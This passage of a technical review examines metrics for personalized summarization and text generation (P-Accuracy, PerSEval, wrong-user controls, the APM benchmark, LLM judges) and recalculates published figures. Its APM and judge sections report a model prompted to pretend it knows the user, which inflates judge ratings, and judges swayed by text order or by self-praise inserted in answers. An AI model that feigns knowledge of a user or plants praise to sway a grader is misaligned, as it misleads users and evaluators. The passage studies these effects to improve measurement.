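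P-Accuracy starts from accuracy and subtracts a penalty for ignoring differences between readers. Vansh and colleagues define it with a formula that simplifies to

P-Accuracy = accuracy − α × S(β × EGISES),

where EGISES is 1 minus responsiveness and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They set α to 0.5, to avoid penalizing a fairly accurate system too heavily, and β to 1, its maximum.

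With these settings, even a perfectly responsive system loses 0.5 × S(0) = 0.25, and a completely unresponsive one loses 0.5 × S(1) = 0.37.

| System | Accuracy | EGISES | Penalty | P-Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Same | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Off-target | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

System Fitted now ranks first by a small margin. The largest and smallest penalties differ by less than 0.12, so a system that is at least 0.12 more accurate than another always scores higher, however unresponsive it is. If System Same reached an average accuracy of 0.70, the highest a single text can achieve for Alice and Bob, it would score 0.334, above System Fitted's 0.329.

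Vansh and colleagues wanted accuracy to dominate P-Accuracy, which they designed to give more realistic accuracy scores rather than a new ranking. They counted a high correlation with ordinary accuracy as a success. Across their ten summarizers, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.82 when accuracy was measured with ROUGE-L and 0.99 with METEOR. (The published table swaps the Spearman and Kendall rows here too.) Because P-Accuracy was built to preserve the accuracy ranking, it can do little to identify the system that personalizes best.

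### Objections to P-Accuracy

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that three defects make P-Accuracy unsuitable for measuring personalization. One is that systems with very different accuracy can get the same score. This is also true of any single number that combines two quantities, including their own PerSEval. The published settings limit the problem, because two systems with equal P-Accuracy can differ in accuracy by at most 0.12.

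They also object that P-Accuracy can be negative. For example, a system with an accuracy of 0.35 and an EGISES of 0.9 scores −0.005. This makes individual scores awkward to interpret but doesn't affect rankings, since adding 0.37 to every score would remove the negative values without changing the order.

The remaining objection is that a more responsive system can score lower than a less responsive one. This happens whenever the less responsive system is sufficiently more accurate, which is reasonable for an accuracy score. But Dasgupta and colleagues give a limiting case that would be an error. For two systems with zero accuracy, they calculate a score of −1 for the perfectly responsive one and −0.37 for the completely unresponsive one, so the worse system scores higher.

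Those values don't follow from an ordinary sigmoid. With the published settings, the scores are −0.25 and −0.37, which are in the right order. The formula −e^(−EGISES) gives −1 and −0.37, so the calculation may have used a different function. With a rising sigmoid, P-Accuracy always favors the more responsive of two equally accurate systems.

Dasgupta and colleagues also report P-Accuracy scores for the ten summarizers as evidence that accuracy dominates. With ROUGE-L, T5 ranks first at 0.492 and BigBird-Pegasus fifth at 0.412. Adding the penalties back gives accuracies of about 0.81 for T5 and 0.70 for BigBird-Pegasus, which are implausibly high for headlines. The order of the ten models is also almost exactly the reverse of the ROUGE-L ranking that Vansh and colleagues reported, where BigBird-Pegasus was first and T5 last. The scores were probably calculated from distances instead of accuracies,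 so they are poor evidence about P-Accuracy. However, the narrow range of the penalty already shows that accuracy dominates.

### How PerSEval works

PerSEval starts from responsiveness instead and reduces it when the outputs are inaccurate. Dasgupta and colleagues summarize the principle as treating a lack of accuracy as a penalty without treating accuracy as a reward. For each reader of an article,

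PerSEval = responsiveness × factor,

where the factor lies between 0 and 1. A system's score is the average over readers and then over articles. It can never exceed the system's responsiveness.

The factor depends on two penalties. The accuracy-drop penalty applies to the whole article and is based on the reader whom the system serves best. If that reader's error is e*, then

accuracy-drop penalty = S(10 × e*/(1 − e*) − 9.21).

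This penalty alone would let a system succeed with one reader and fail the rest. The inconsistency penalty is meant to catch such cases by comparing each reader's error with the best one. For a reader with error e, when the average error for the article is ē,

inconsistency penalty = S(10 × (e − e*)/(ē − e*) − 9.21).

The two penalties then determine the factor:

factor = 1 − S(50.1 × (accuracy-drop penalty + inconsistency penalty) − 6.91).

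The constants come from powers of ten in the published formulas: the natural logarithms of 10⁴ and 10³, and 10 to the power 1.7. The formulas also add a tiny number to the denominators to prevent division by zero.

System Fitted has an error of 0.40 for both Alice and Bob. The ratio e*/(1 − e*) is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the accuracy-drop penalty is S(−2.54) = 0.073. Since the two errors are equal, the inconsistency penalty is S(−9.21) = 0.0001. The factor is 1 − S(50.1 × 0.073 − 6.91) = 0.96, and the score is 0.83 × 0.96 = 0.80.

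| System | Responsiveness | Error for each reader | Factor | PerSEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Same | 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Off-target | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most people would expect this ranking, and the gap is wide. Swapping System Fitted's two summaries can change its PerSEval score but not its responsiveness, because PerSEval compares each summary with its own reader's reference.

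### A cutoff between 0.40 and 0.45

System Fitted's high score depends on its error being just below the value at which the factor drops steeply. Dasgupta and colleagues do not tabulate this drop, but it follows from their formulas. The values below assume that every reader has the same error.

| Error | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.35 | 0.997 |
| 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 0.43 | 0.26 |
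| 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 0.002 |

If both of System Fitted's errors rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and its responsiveness stayed the same, its PerSEval score would fall from 0.80 to about 0.002. At errors below this range, accuracy hardly affects the score. A perfectly responsive system would score 0.999 if it matched every reference exactly and 0.997 if every summary were 0.35 away from its reference. PerSEval therefore works almost like an accuracy threshold, with systems that meet it scored on responsiveness.

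The error at which the factor drops depends on a tuned exponent, set to 1.7. If the exponent were 1, the factor would be 0.99 at an error of 0.45 and 0.51 at an error of 0.50. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the exponent as preventing a sharp drop, but raising it makes the drop happen at a lower error.

What an error of 0.42 means also depends on the distance measure. Few generated headlines are that close to the one a reader wrote when measured by ROUGE-L, but almost any fluent text on the right subject might be when measured by BERTScore. The effect is visible in the average factor, which is PerSEval divided by responsiveness for the same summarizers.

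| Summarizer | Responsiveness, ROUGE-L | PerSEval, ROUGE-L | Average factor | Responsiveness, BERTScore | PerSEval, BERTScore | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird-Pegasus | 0.676 | 0.205 | 0.30 | 0.610 | 0.320 | 0.52 |
| SimCLS | 0.571 | 0.079 | 0.14 | 0.528 | 0.286 | 0.54 |
| BRIO | 0.520 | 0.030 | 0.06 | 0.428 | 0.242 | 0.57 |
| PENS-NAML T1 | 0.131 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.54 |

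With BERTScore, the accuracy penalty multiplies responsiveness by about 0.54 for nearly all ten models, so it does almost nothing to separate good models from bad ones. With ROUGE-L, the penalty removes between 70% and 94% of the score and changes the order of the models. BRIO, for instance, falls from third to fifth.

### Readers with unequal errors

A different problem with the inconsistency penalty is that the size of the gap between readers makes no difference unless it is as tiny as the number added to the denominator. Suppose an article has two readers and the system serves one slightly better than the other. The average error is halfway between their errors, so the worse-served reader's error is always twice as far above the best error as the average is. The penalty is then S(20 − 9.21), which is almost 1, and the factor is practically 0.

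For example, System Fitted could improve Alice's summary so that her error falls from 0.40 to 0.39 and leave Bob's unchanged. If the system's responsiveness stayed at 0.83, Alice's score would rise slightly to 0.82, but Bob's would drop from 0.80 to 0. Improving one summary would therefore lower the system's average from 0.80 to 0.41.

Adding readers doesn't solve this, because whenever errors differ, at least one reader has an error above the average, and that reader's factor is close to 0. The table compares two systems that each serve four readers.

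| System | Readers' errors | Readers' factors | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate for every reader | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Equally inaccurate for every reader | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first system is better for all four readers, but its factor is about half that of the second. Real errors are almost never equal, so this penalty affects nearly every article. It probably explains why PerSEval scores with BERTScore are about half the responsiveness scores.

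The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* describes the two penalties as a way to keep high responsiveness from hiding poor accuracy. The penalties do this for System Off-target, but the inconsistency penalty also hides good accuracy. Basing that penalty on the absolute gap between readers, rather than the gap relative to the average, would avoid that problem.

### Testing PerSEval with human ratings

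Vansh and colleagues had considered a direct human test of EGISES impractical, but Dasgupta and colleagues found a way to collect some of the necessary judgments. They showed 169 graduate students pairs of summaries of a news article and asked them to rate each pair's similarity from 1 (almost entirely different) to 6 (almost the same). Each student saw six pairs, five from different summarizers and one made up of the headlines that two readers had written for themselves. The students were not told where each pair came from.

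Each article needed two completed questionnaires to cover all ten summarizers, so the ratings cover at most 84 articles if each student completed one. The researchers then computed PerSEval with the students' ratings in place of the automatic distances, and correlated the results with the original scores across the ten summarizers.

This tests only part of the metric. The students compared summaries with each other and references with each other, which provides the information needed to measure responsiveness, but they never compared a summary with the reference it was supposed to match. KDM Lab's *PerSEval experiments*, the research group's published code, confirms that the survey contains no such ratings. The code uses an automatic distance instead, ROUGE-L by default. The distances from each text to the article are also automatic. The two penalties that distinguish PerSEval from responsiveness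 are therefore calculated without any human judgment of accuracy, even in the "human" version.

The paper's abstract gives a Pearson correlation of 0.73, a Spearman correlation of 0.62 and a Kendall correlation of 0.42, while its conclusion gives 0.79, 0.68 and 0.47. (Pearson's coefficient compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks.) The figures are for PerSEval with InfoLM, the best of seven distances. The results depend heavily on the choice of distance and on which automatic measure stands in for human judgments of accuracy. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across seven of these measures.

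| Distance used in PerSEval | Lowest Spearman correlation | Highest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLM | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.32 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | −0.37 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| BLEU | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | −0.10 | 0.50 |

Of the 49 combinations, 21 have a negative correlation. InfoLM is the only distance whose correlation is positive with every stand-in, which is some evidence in its favor. But the researchers tried 11 values of the exponent and chose 1.7 because it gave the highest correlations with these same ratings. They had no separate ratings to check the result, so the main figures they report are probably too high.

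Ten systems are also very few for a rank correlation. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation needs to reach about 0.65 and a Kendall correlation about 0.51, so the correlations of 0.62 and 0.42 are not significant. A single outlier can make a Pearson correlation high. With METEOR as the distance and ROUGE-SU4 as the stand-in, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 but the Spearman correlation is −0.10. BigBird-Pegasus has a PerSEval score of 0.168 in this version and no other model exceeds 0.019, so the 0.98 probably reflects little more than agreement about BigBird-Pegasus.

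The mix of summarizers raises a further doubt. Five of the ten received each reader's own headline as part of the input, and PerSEval with InfoLM ranks all five above the others. That split alone determines the order of 25 of the 45 pairs of models. If the human version also ranked those five above the others but ordered the models within each group at random, the Kendall correlation would average 0.56. The actual correlation is 0.42, which means the rankings disagree on 13 pairs. Either the human version doesn't fully separate the groups, or the two versions disagree on most pairs within them.

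Dasgupta and colleagues also tried to use two collections of OpenAI summaries that people had rated for quality, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. These summaries weren't written for particular readers, so the researchers made artificial references by joining the summaries each annotator had rated highest. With ROUGE-L as both the distance and the stand-in, the Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.80 on the news articles and −0.80 on the Reddit posts. They concluded that differences in quality ratings cannot replace direct judgments of similarity.

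A test of stability was more successful. The ranking of the ten summarizers stayed the same on random samples with as little as 20% of the data, for all seven distances. This shows that the ranking does not depend on a few articles, though a metric that measures the wrong thing can be just as stable.

### Does the penalty change the ranking?

Dasgupta and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.997 between the PerSEval and EGISES rankings, depending on the distance measure. They argue that any value below 1 shows that PerSEval's extra penalties matter, since identical rankings would make the penalties pointless for comparing systems. But correlations this high suggest that the penalties rarely matter, at least for the ten models tested.

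The reported correlations do not match the scores in the same paper, however. Recalculating them gives the following values for four of the distances.

| Distance | Reported correlation | Recalculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| InfoLM | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The recalculated values for METEOR and InfoLM support the researchers' argument better than the reported ones. With InfoLM, for example, BigBird-Pegasus ranks fifth by EGISES but first by PerSEval. The recalculated values for ROUGE-L and BERTScore weaken the argument, and with BERTScore, EGISES and PerSEval rank the models identically. Rounding creates some ties in the published scores, but too few to explain the discrepancies.

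Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether a separate accuracy ranking adds anything. They added each model's PerSEval rank to its rank on an accuracy metric. The Spearman correlation with the human version fell from 0.68 for PerSEval alone to 0.63 with BLEU, 0.17 with ROUGE-L and −0.34 with InfoLM. They conclude that accuracy rankings are redundant at best and misleading at worst. But the human version already contains PerSEval's accuracy penalties, so the comparison favors PerSEval. It also doesn't show that readers would be equally happy with two systems that have the same PerSEval score but different accuracy.

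The researchers suggest PerSEval for news and meeting minutes, where readers want different content, and ordinary accuracy measures for summaries of research papers, where the main contributions should be the same for everyone. They see a use for P-Accuracy when accuracy matters most but the systems also claim to personalize. Their example is a government unit that monitors events and whose members share the same known interests.

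### Results since 2024

PerSEval has become the group's usual test for new personalized summarizers. In their 2025 study of training data, Chatterjee and colleagues created extra reading histories by exchanging segments between users' histories. This raised PerSEval scores, calculated with ROUGE-SU4, by an average of 61.2%, and by up to 75% for a version of PENS-NRMS T2. Such percentages can describe very small absolute changes. That model scored 0.004 in the 2024 results, so a 75% increase would bring it to only 0.007.

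In 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues compared a headline generator trained on several kinds of user history with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model given two examples in its prompt. The trained system scored 0.355 on PerSEval with METEOR, and DeepSeek scored 0.174. But human raters judged the two systems' headlines nearly the same in similarity to the readers' own, at 3.21 for the trained system and 3.12 for DeepSeek out of 6, and the BERTScores were 90.84 and 90.87 out of 100. Other overlap measures favored the trained system, which scored 41.32 on ROUGE-SU4 to DeepSeek's 29.42. A steep cutoff could turn a moderate difference in word overlap into a doubled PerSEval score, although the trained system may also have been more responsive.

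PerSEval can also change much less than accuracy, or in the opposite direction. *Not All Is Lost* tests a method for recovering information about a user's preferences that a model failed to pass on to its final stage. The method raised the ROUGE-L of a DeepSeek model by 53% but two versions of its PerSEval score by only 5% and 9%. For IMPerSumm, a personalized summarizer, ROUGE-L fell by 3% while the two PerSEval scores rose by 21% and 25%. The paper concludes that general text quality and personalization are different things.

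Another possible explanation for the DeepSeek result is that most of the improvement occurred on articles that remained beyond the cutoff. If a model's accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.30, it has improved by 50%, but its error is still 0.70 and its factor is still practically 0. To check this, researchers would need to report responsiveness and error separately, along with the share of readers whose factor is close to 0.

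A paper from outside the group, *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), objects that EGISES and PerSEval rank outputs but cannot determine whether a single summary is helpful to a particular reader. Both also need reference summaries, which meeting participants usually have not written. The paper proposes P-MESA, which needs no reference and scores a summary for one reader on seven qualities, including relevance, completeness and how well it suits what the reader already knows.

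## Testing with the wrong user's information

A user's past writing can improve a model's output for reasons that have little to do with that user, for example by showing how long a headline should be. A wrong-user control measures this effect by replacing the user's context with another person's, or with a scrambled version, and scoring the output against the same reference. Writing "own", "other" and "none" for the accuracy with the user's context, another person's context and no context,

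own − none = (own − other) + (other − none).

The left side is the gain over the generic output, and only the first term on the right is specific to the user. If another person's context helps as much as the user's own, that term is zero and none of the gain is personal. In Salemi and colleagues' test on email subject lines, a random email from anyone's history gave 88% of the improvement that a random email from the sender gave.

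The result also depends on who the other person is. A random stranger usually writes about different subjects, so a sports reporter's headlines may not help with a banking reporter's story, even if the two have the same style. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, tried to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the person. They added one past record to each prompt on six LaMP tasks. Other users' records that resembled the request improved results on two tasks and worsened them on four, while similar records from the user's own history helped on almost all six. They concluded that personal information matters more than similarity of subject.

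Their control was fairly weak, however, because they searched for similar records in a random pool no larger than the average user's history. People often return to the same subjects, so the best match in the user's own history was probably closer to the request than anything in the pool.

### Matched records from other users

Liu and colleagues matched the records much more closely. For each past document that their method, ENOUGH, could add to a prompt, they looked for other people's documents from the same task with similar content, length, date and relevance to the request. They did not match on what the other person had done with the content, so a news article's match would be a similar article with another journalist's headline.

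The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on six LaMP tasks. The quality index combines the tasks' usual scores, scaled so that the result with the user's own records is 100. The gain is the increase in the reference's log probability compared with using a generic prompt.

| Records in the prompt | Quality index | Gain per token | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 | 100% |
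| Matched, from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 | 59% |
| Random, from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 12% |

The drop from 100.0 to 99.1 is small, but prompts without any records still scored 96.15 in another of Liu and colleagues' tests. If the two indices are comparable, the user's own records add about 3.9 points and matched records from other users add about 3.0, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement in quality doesn't depend on the records being the user's own.

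The personal share appears larger when measured by likelihood. The gain falls from 0.041 to 0.024 with another user's records, so 41% of it depends on having the user's own. The difference of 0.017 makes each reference token about 1.7% more likely, and a ten-token reference headline about 19% more likely. Quality may change less because the model always chose the most likely next token, and a slight change in probability often doesn't change that choice.

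These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The matched test seems to have replaced one record at a time. ENOUGH's prompts probably contained fewer than three records on average, so much of the context would still have been the user's own, and the test would underestimate the personal share. But the researchers trained ENOUGH to prefer records that do better than matched replacements, which favors the user's own records in this test. They also found enough good matches for only 87.5% of the records and excluded the rest, which may have been the most distinctive.

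Liu and colleagues say that the difference is not a causal effect of who the user is. For example, a researcher's earlier titles may contain the name of a system that also appears in the new title, and matching papers by subject would not remove that advantage.

Matching users closely can also hide real personalization. Suppose Carol reads the same news about civilians as Alice. System Fitted could write Alice an equally good summary from Carol's history, so a control that used Carol would show no gain from using Alice's own. But the summary would still depend on what Alice likes to read. The more closely the two match, the more the test is limited to what is unique to Alice.

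### When the wrong context does harm

A large drop after a swap doesn't prove that the user's own context helped, because the wrong context can make an output worse than it would be with no context. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. They tested a model with 3 billion parameters on an older LaMP task, assigning a news article to one of 15 categories. A trained add-on compressed six of the user's past articles into a form the model could read.

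| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Invented history with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, using a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, using the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A user's own history improved performance by 2.3 percentage points over a model that had learned to work without one. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, which overstates personalization because 7.8 of those points came from the harm done by the wrong history. Removing the history from a model trained to use it, and treating that as the generic baseline, also overstates the gain, at 4.8 points, because the model is poorly prepared for a missing history.

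Most of the swap's effect came from the subjects in the history. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles with their category labels, the gap between results with the user's own labels and with a random user's was 8.7 points, 86% of the original gap. With the invented histories, assembled from other people's articles, the gap between the right and wrong history was only 0.9 points.

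Part of the remaining advantage may come from the model having seen particular users in training. For people in the training data, using their own history scored 3.2 points higher than using a similar user's. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered the score for new users by 7.9 points, so on that test alone, personalization would have appeared to work well for them.

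The study used a small model and short histories. On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history and a random user's gave almost the same results. Generated paper titles, for instance, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.5008 with the right history and 0.5006 with the wrong one. This could mean that the tasks need little personal information or that the compression lost it.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reports some contrary evidence. The researchers used a person's history to calculate how a model should change to make fewer errors, then checked whether the same change would help with that person's new requests. On news categorization and film tagging, people's own histories worked better on average than histories from random users or from users with matching labels. The researchers had already removed the average effect of the labels, so the histories seem to contain something personal beyond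 them. But the researchers measured whether a change pointed in a helpful direction, which is weak evidence of how much the final answers would improve.

Recommenders can show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Some video recommenders give each user separate weights for images, sound and text, in case some people choose videos by how they look and others by what they are about. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of setting these weights against one set shared by all users. The recommender learned each user's tastes in both cases, so the comparison tested only the weights.

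On one dataset, giving users the weights of other, equally active users reduced accuracy by 4.64 percentage points. Yet users' own weights were 0.69 points less accurate than a single set shared by all users. The system had calculated each user's weights from the same numbers that represented that user's tastes elsewhere in the recommender, so swapping the weights disrupted the connection between the two. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the weights from separate numbers, swapping them reduced accuracy by only 0.02 points.

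Zheng and colleagues also planted artificial preferences in the data to check that their swap test could detect real ones, and it did. None of the six methods beat the single set of weights on every dataset and measure. They call the swap test necessary but not sufficient, and recommend always reporting it with the gain over the best non-personalized alternative.

### Tracing an output to its user

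A matching test measures whether an output can be traced to its user from among many. It uses other users' information in scoring, by comparing each finished output with the right user's profile and with other people's. Unlike inter-user distance and responsiveness, it could detect that System Fitted had swapped Alice's and Bob's summaries.

In *Apollonion*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. They wrote profiles of 11 users from their purchases and had language models answer five questions for each user. They measured how similar a response was to a profile by multiplying their embeddings. A model succeeded if a user's profile was more similar to the response written for that user than to the responses written for the other ten.

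GPT-4 succeeded 25.5% of the time, GPT-3.5 21.8%, and Baichuan2, a Chinese model, 10.1%. Guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time. With only 55 responses per model, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is two responses, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better when the right response only had to be in the top three.

The easiest way to pass the test is to repeat the user's profile, as with scores that count words from the profile, because no other response resembles the profile as closely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect language models to give sensible replies anyway. A good answer can also fail the test. If six of the 11 users like spicy food, the same restaurant may suit all six, and nobody could tell from the recommendation which of them had asked.

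Copying helps less when the test uses later behavior. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a profile based on three months of a user's purchases and asked it to pick that user from a group of five, using only what each had bought in the next two months. GPT-4 picked correctly 75% of the time with profiles it had written itself and 51% of the time with simple lists of frequent and recent purchases, compared with 20% by chance. The profiles therefore contained lasting information about their owners, but the test doesn't show whether a chatbot's responses use it.

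### APM: random links between traits and preferences

In their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), Spohn and colleagues instead give the system the right user's information but randomize what it implies. Each simulated user has traits, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or tech-savvy, that affect how they phrase their requests. Users also prefer certain styles of response, such as persuasive, gentle or casual. The benchmark links traits to styles at random and hides the links from the system. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next.

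For each user, a(i) is 1 if the user has trait i, −1 if the user has the opposite trait, and 0 if the trait doesn't apply. C(j, i) is the random link between trait i and style j. A model judge, which is a language model that scores outputs, rates how strongly a response shows each style from 1 to 10. Then

preference for style j = sum over traits i of C(j, i) × a(i),

reward = sum over styles j of (preference for style j) × (judge's score for style j).

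Suppose the traits are enthusiastic and anxious, and the styles are persuasive and gentle. Dana is enthusiastic and the opposite of anxious, so her values are 1 and −1. The benchmark links enthusiasm to persuasive responses and anxiety to gentle ones, and each link is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If both links are 1, Dana wants persuasive but not gentle responses.

A generic response scores 3 for persuasiveness and 9 for gentleness, perhaps because the judge overrates it. A personalized system that has learned the links can score 8 or 2 for persuasiveness and 9 or 5 for gentleness, depending on what Dana wants.

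| What Dana wants | Reward for the generic response | Reward for the personalized response |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, not gentle | 3 − 9 = −6 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Persuasive and gentle | 3 + 9 = 12 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Neither | −3 − 9 = −12 | −2 − 5 = −7 |
| Gentle, not persuasive | −3 + 9 = 6 | −2 + 9 = 7 |
| Average | 0 | 5 |

If the judge added another point to every score for gentleness, the averages would still be 0 and 5.

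The general proof works the same way. The benchmark draws the links independently of the user, the request and the generic response, so the expected value of each product is the product of the expected values:

expected reward = sum over i and j of E[C(j, i)] × E[a(i) × judge's score for style j].

Each link averages 0, so every term is 0. The judge's bias makes no difference because it affects only the second factor, which is multiplied by 0. Spohn and colleagues also prove that if every set of preferences is as likely as its opposite, one generic response beats another exactly half the time, counting ties as half a win.

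Both results are averages over many random mappings. In a single mapping, the generic response in the example could score anything from −12 to 12. Spohn and colleagues therefore averaged over ten mappings and compared each system with a generic response for the same user.

### Pretending to know the user

Spohn and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why the protection against bias matters. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests without any information about the user. In one version, they told the model to write as if it knew the user well, and in another, to be warm. A model judge then rated how personalized the responses were. The judge saw either no profile, a random list of traits, or a random description of a person.

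| Instruction | Judge sees no profile | Judge sees traits | Judge sees a description | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Act as if you know the user | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Be warm | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |

Pretending to know the user raised the rating from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no profile. Giving the judge a profile greatly reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Such judges take profiles into account, since scrambling the profile in *UXBench Pro* (2026) removed 57% of its effect on a judge's preferences. The ratings with a description are hard to interpret because one of them, 0.81, is below the stated scale of 1 to 10.

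The judge also gave higher scores to better writing. With a list of traits, it rated Qwen3.5-27B at 4.87 and a much smaller Qwen model at 3.41, though neither model had any information about the user. However, quality can't explain the effect of pretending, because pretending lowered the judge's rating of overall quality from 8.06 to 6.46.

The balanced score imitates APM's random links. For each of ten styles, a coin flip determines whether to keep the judge's score or subtract it from 11, and the results are averaged. This construction means that any system without user context should score about 5.5, as all of these did. The experiment therefore illustrates the proof but isn't separate evidence for it.

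### Results on APM

The main tests used ten traits and ten styles, with one trait per user. Another language model rewrote ordinary requests to fit each user's trait, and the system saw two of these as the user's history. Spohn and colleagues compared three methods, each of which could learn from a simulated user's ratings of responses for 4,000 training users:

- **Routing** trains a classifier to predict from the history which style matters most to the user, then instructs the language model to follow or avoid that style.
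- **Retrieval** finds three training users with similar histories and adds examples or summaries of what they liked to the prompt.
- **Prompt optimization** converts the history into a learned input that steers the model.

The table shows the number of users for whom each method beat the generic response, divided by the number for whom it did worse.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
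| Second generic response | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimization | 1.00 | not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing did best on both models. A ratio of 1.79 means it won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Retrieval helped only the larger model, and prompt optimization didn't help. Even when the researchers told the larger model the user's true preference, it won only 74% of the time. This is partly because generic responses sometimes match a preference by chance and short factual answers leave little room for style.

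Most of the difficulty is in working out what the user wants. Routing's ratio on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.79 to 2.21 with four past requests instead of two, and fell to 1.23 with only 500 training users.

Routing had an advantage in this setup because it chooses one style from the same list that the benchmark scores, and each user had exactly one preferred or disliked style. But the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same when Spohn and colleagues linked every trait to every style with random strengths.

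The proof guarantees that a generic system scores zero on average, but not that positive scores are accurate. A judge that can't distinguish persuasive writing from unpersuasive writing would give every system a score near zero. The methods also learn from the judge's ratings, so they may pick up its quirks. No real person wrote the requests or rated the responses, and the benchmark covers only style. It doesn't test whether a system can recall that someone is vegetarian or select the half of an article that Alice wants to read.

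Random links also keep a system from benefiting from sensible guesses. A good assistant might respond gently to someone who sounds anxious, or skip the basics for someone who is tech-savvy. On APM, both guesses are wrong as often as they are right, so an assistant that relied on them would average zero, just like one that ignored the user. To do better, a system has to learn the links from other users' ratings and then recognize the relevant traits in a new user's requests. Spohn and colleagues chose this design to keep stereotypes from raising scores, but it also means that assumptions that are true of real people don't raise them.

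## Language models as judges of personalization

In APM, the model judge only rates style, and the random links cancel its biases. Most studies use a judge for a harder task, which is to decide whether a response suits a particular person. The reliability of these judgments depends on what the researchers show the judge and on the form of its verdict.

A judge's prompt contains the user's request, one or two responses and instructions for scoring. Researchers may also add user context, a reference the user wrote, or both. In *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on assistants with long-term memory, the judge receives a list of traits the user has revealed, the current request and the response, and returns one score from 1 to 5. A response that uses several relevant traits gets 5, a helpful generic response gets 3, and one that contradicts a known preference gets 1. On this scale, a correct answer to a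 request with nothing to personalize, such as converting miles to kilometers, gets only 3.

A single holistic score of this kind leaves the weight of each criterion up to the judge. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) instead uses a judge that compares two texts separately on quality, relevance and personalization. The results are converted into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

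Some evidence suggests that judging separate criteria is more dependable than giving an overall verdict. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 model judges compare responses overall and on 87 attributes. Even when their overall verdicts differed, judges agreed on which response had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. The disagreement seems to come largely from how judges weight the attributes, so an overall score mixes the judge's priorities with the user's.

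Pairwise comparison spares the judge from keeping a consistent scale, but the order of the texts can affect the verdict. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, found that swapping two texts changed the winner in 88% of cases when the judge was Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. A judge that picked at random would change its verdict half the time, so Gemma 2 was choosing mostly by position. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average them:

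score for A = (probability that A wins when shown first + 1 − probability that B wins when shown first) / 2.

If text A wins with probability 0.7 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its score is the average, 0.65. Scoring one text at a time avoids order effects but has other problems. For example, adding a sentence that called the answer the best possible raised Gemma 2's scores by 12.9% on average.

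### Comparing a text with its reference, aspect by aspect

ExPerT uses many small judgments instead of a single verdict. A language model splits the generated text and the user's own text into aspects, each with the sentences that support it. It then looks for a match for each aspect in the other text. For each match, it judges, yes or no, whether the supporting sentences agree in content and whether they agree in style. Each yes is worth half a point.

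Suppose a user's review of some headphones covers sound, comfort, battery life and price, while the generated review covers sound, comfort, battery life, color and delivery.

| Aspect | Same content | Same style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comfort | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Battery life | No | No | 0 |
| Price | No match | No match | 0 |
| Color | No match | No match | 0 |
| Delivery | No match | No match | 0 |

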